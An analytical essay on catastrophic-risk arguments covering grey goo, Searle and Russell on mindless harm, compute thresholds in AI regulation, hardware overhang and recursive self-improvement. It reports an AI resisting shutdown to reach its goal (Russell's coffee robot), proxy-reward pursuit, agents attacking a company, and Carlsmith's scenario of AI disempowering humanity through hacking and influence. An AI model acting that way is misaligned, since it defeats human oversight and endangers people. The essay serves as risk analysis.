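A virus can kill millions of people without having a mind, so very small machines might cause a catastrophe even if miniaturisation never leads to intelligence. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed such a machine, called an assembler, to carry out Feynman's idea of arranging atoms one by one. In a passage quoted in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), he compares it to a factory smaller than a living cell, with conveyor belts inside and arms outside that can build copies of the whole device. An assembler made of a million atoms could have ten thousand moving parts.

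One assembler would take far too long to build anything large, so Drexler needed assemblers that could copy themselves. He imagined one that makes a copy in 1,000 seconds. If every copy does the same, the number doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours there are

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

Artificial replicators that doubled in a little under 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, if they didn't run out of materials first. People came to call this danger grey goo. Some bacteria double in about 20 minutes, but they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Drexler worried that artificial replicators might be tougher than anything alive.

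Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought assemblers could not work. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* explains his two objections. The arms that move an atom are made of atoms too, so not enough arms would fit around the place where the atoms have to react. The arms would also stick to the atom they were moving. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, but it took 22 hours at four degrees above absolute zero. Drexler replied that the molecular machines in cells build proteins without any such arms. That is true, but cells build only certain kinds of molecule, whereas Drexler wanted to build almost anything.

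In *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones draws a different lesson from cells. At the scale of their molecules, heat constantly jostles every part, surfaces stick together strongly, and water creates so much drag that momentum hardly matters. Cells exploit these conditions with molecules that assemble themselves and work by changing shape, whereas Drexler wanted something closer to ordinary machinery. If Drexler's plan rests on the wrong lessons from biology, Jones doubts that AI would make it work. Genewein and colleagues likewise caution that even a superintelligent AI might not be able to reshape matter at will with tiny robots.

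These objections apply more to Drexler's machinery than to replication itself, since bacteria already replicate. But Drexler himself stopped regarding grey goo as the main danger. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A factory the size of a desktop printer, with tiny parts fixed inside it, would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to take on the harder task of building a replicator that could survive outside. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario an "obsolete distraction", though he accepted that it was physically possible. He now worried most about deliberate uses of the technology, such as making powerful weapons that don't replicate. His argument is much more reassuring about accidents than about someone who wants to build a replicator to do harm.

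Drexler also linked small machines to AI. Assemblers could build much faster computers, and automated design systems running on them could design machines too complicated for people to design. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, notes that this wouldn't require human-level intelligence, and that people with pencil and paper could no longer design today's complex systems. A page in its archives describes how such systems might design new products thousands of times faster than teams of engineers. If so, progress in hardware could speed up dangerous engineering while machines still lacked general intelligence.

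### Whether harm requires a mind

In 2014 Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for The New York Review of Books. He accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone they recognised as human. But he thought it unrealistic to worry that computers would set out on their own to destroy people, because computers have no beliefs, desires or motives and only behave as if they did.

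The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers this kind of objection in *Human Compatible* (2019). Suppose an expert analyses a program and finds that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan that beats its opponent. Learning whether the program is conscious would not change the expert's prediction.

Russell also explains why a machine might do great harm without malice. People give it an objective that leaves out most of what they care about. If it can control many things and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extremes. A system told only to make a factory as profitable as possible will dump all the waste into the river if that saves even a penny. Nearly any objective also gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no wish to live. A robot told to fetch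 coffee, for example, has a reason to resist because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

Russell's argument about danger is stronger than Searle's. On Searle's account Deep Blue had no desire to win, but it still beat Kasparov. The agents that attacked an outside company in July 2026 did the same damage whether or not they had real motives. But Russell shows only that a very capable machine with a badly chosen objective would be dangerous, not that anyone will build one. Language models are also much better than his factory system at guessing what people have left unsaid, though training that rewards a measurable result can still teach them to pursue that result instead of what people intended.

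Someone who thinks computation never makes a mind should be as worried about capable machines as anyone else. They may even think more is at stake, because if machines that can't experience anything replaced people, nobody would be left to enjoy what the machines built.

It is harder to say how much harm such machines could do. Carlsmith argues that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity through ordinary means such as hacking, money and influence over people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this argument needs much more detailed support. He notes growing agreement that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably not end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. This is a good reason not to conclude quickly that dangerous machines would end humanity, but a disaster far short of that could still kill an enormous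 number of people.

### Measuring danger by compute

If computing power brings intelligence, the danger should grow with compute. Governments can track compute because large training runs need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Genewein and colleagues think the growth of compute is easier to forecast than the abilities it will bring, because that growth has been fairly steady for at least a decade.

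The danger would also spread as compute became cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of the compute needed for a fixed AI task falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and $15,000 in eight. They expect several recent achievements to become cheap, including a search that found nearly a thousand weaknesses in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and drafted repairs for them. A criminal could use the same ability to find weaknesses to exploit.

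European law treats training compute as a sign of ability. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A California law passed in 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

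The training run described earlier, for a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Training the same model on 24 trillion tokens would put it just above the threshold and make it somewhat better, but its abilities would not jump at that point.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency cause a bigger problem. How long a fixed line stays useful depends greatly on which of the earlier estimates of the yearly gain is right:

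| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOPs needed after four years to match a model that took 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

In the middle case, a developer could match the model with about an eightieth of the compute and stay far below the line. The leading developers also use about four times as much training compute each year, so the line covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. The smallest gain may be the most realistic for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues put progress at about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the largest, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If that is right, a fixed line stays useful for longer.

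Training compute also doesn't account for what people do with a finished model. OpenAI's o1 scored much higher when it could choose among 1,000 answers, and a different harness greatly changed Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Because neither change adds to training compute, neither would alter a model's legal position.

The threshold is still useful because developers can calculate compute before training, whereas they can't test a model until it exists. The European Commission can also change the threshold or designate a smaller model, and a developer can argue that a larger one is harmless. This makes compute a reasonable first sign of which models need examining, but a poor reason to assume that every model below the threshold is safe.

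### Hardware waiting for a program

Tracking compute would give much less warning if general intelligence depends on a program that nobody has found. Companies would keep installing chips, AI systems would keep falling short of general intelligence, and people might conclude that more chips were harmless. Then someone could find the program and run it on all the hardware that already existed. This surplus of computing power, which a new program could use at once, is called a hardware overhang.

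A cluster of 100,000 Rubin chips gives an idea of the possible size. It does 5 × 10²¹ operations a second in theory, and Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain is 10¹⁵. If the new program were as efficient as a brain and 4-bit numbers were good enough, the cluster could run

5 × 10²¹ / 10¹⁵ = 5 million

copies at human speed. At a more realistic 10 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, it could run half a million.

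Memory could reduce this much further. Storing one byte for each of a brain's synapses takes about 350 chips. Those chips could do the arithmetic for 17,500 copies, which could all share the stored numbers as long as the numbers stayed the same. But Sutton and others think the missing ability is to keep learning on the job. If every copy changed its own connections extensively, each would need separate storage, and the whole cluster would have room for fewer than 300. The size of the overhang therefore depends heavily on what the missing program is like.

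In 2010 the researchers Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that if software is the obstacle, a later breakthrough could cause a more sudden jump in AI capability than an early one, because more hardware would be available to run it. A pause in AI research might then make the eventual jump larger if companies went on making chips. Slower growth in hardware would make it smaller, so people who think software is the obstacle still have a reason to care how many chips exist.

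Bostrom suggested that a single clever insight about software might produce superintelligence. Thorstad replies that this is possible but that Bostrom gives no evidence for it. The history of the transformer supports Thorstad somewhat, since about three years passed between its invention and GPT-3. But developers spent some of that time obtaining more compute. In a hardware overhang they would already have enough, though they might still need months to train the new program.

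Even existing methods create a small overhang, because training a model takes much more compute than running it. After the 70-billion-parameter training run, the developer could use the same number of operations to generate 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on. So the first system to reach a dangerous level of ability would probably soon exist in multiple copies.

### Faster minds and better minds

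In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of superintelligence that matter here, much as Vinge had done. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking.

People would probably get more warning of a speed superintelligence. Its first version might run at human speed or slower, so researchers could test it and follow its reasoning. They could also estimate from hardware trends when it would become ten or a thousand times faster. But once it was fast, they would have little time to react, because at 10,000 times human speed it would do 27 years of thinking in a day.

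A mind much faster than a person's would still have to wait for physical processes. Cells in a laboratory would grow no faster, and a factory would take as long to build. Distance would also matter more. If the mind were a million times faster, a signal to the other side of the Earth would seem to it to take most of a day. A very fast mind would therefore have to fit in a small space, because signals cannot travel faster than light, as Feynman pointed out for computers in 1959.

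A quality superintelligence might arrive with less warning, because a better program could produce it with no visible change in hardware. Testers might also miss the danger. They can tell that a chess program has won without seeing why its moves were good, but if a plan unfolds over years, they can't check the result until it's too late. On the other hand, better thinking may need larger models and more training, in which case the increase in compute would still give some warning.

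Real systems may not fit neatly into either category. Current agents already surpass most people in speed and some kinds of mathematics but are still weak at other work. A test for one kind of superiority could easily miss another.

### Whether AI can speed up its own progress

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". How much warning people would get then depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Bostrom put this as

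rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty

Suppose a machine's design effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*, while the difficulty of improving it falls as 1/*I*. The rate of improvement is then proportional to *I*². Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad notes that in a famous 1960 model, human population grows in a similar way and becomes infinite by 2026.

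Thorstad allows that machines may reach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. He argues that such a strong claim needs unusually strong evidence. He expects good ideas to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because companies did far more research as it became 18 times less productive.

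He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The need to build factories and supply energy also limits progress, as do the laws of physics. He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become more intelligent by the same factor. Exponential growth in compute has brought roughly steady gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

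These are strong reasons to doubt growth without limit, and Bostrom's assumption that the difficulty falls so quickly looks especially weak. But these reasons are less reassuring about a short burst of growth. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond what people already know. If research became ten times faster before it hit a bottleneck, a decade of progress could take a year, leaving governments very little time to respond.

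### Software progress on a fixed supply of chips

New chips take years to design and manufacture, so a very fast burst would have to come mainly from software. Cunningham and colleagues show how much then depends on the way software and compute combine. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, *T* training compute and *C* capability. The usual assumption is

*C* = *A* × *T*

so better algorithms can raise capability indefinitely, even if *T* never changes. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important algorithms help much more at large scale. An extreme version of this is

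*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases *C* from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 then adds nothing until someone gets more compute.

Nobody knows how close the real relationship is to this extreme. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their compute kept growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them. Testing ideas also takes compute. By one estimate, 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend much of their time waiting for them.

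Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI's help with research is already strong enough to keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or compute. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the single scale that Ho and colleagues devised for comparing models. From recent trends, they assume that a small percentage increase in research effort brings an equal percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency. A 1 per cent increase in efficiency then adds about 0.065 points to the index. For each point gained to lead to more than one further point, it must raise research effort by at least

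1 / 6.5 ≈ 15 per cent

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

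The conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues think that people probably overstated the fourfold gain, which would make the true figure lower. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The 15 per cent threshold also depends on their assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They list another estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent if research effort grew no faster than they assume. The feedback would then already be strong enough. In a note published by METR (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

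A rapid acceleration would leave less time to develop safeguards. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems that could fully build their own successors might also increase the risk that people lose control of them. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration would probably come first in work with easily checked results, such as programming and mathematics, while messier work improved slowly. It is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so AI systems could become very dangerous at hacking while they were still poor at much of what people do.
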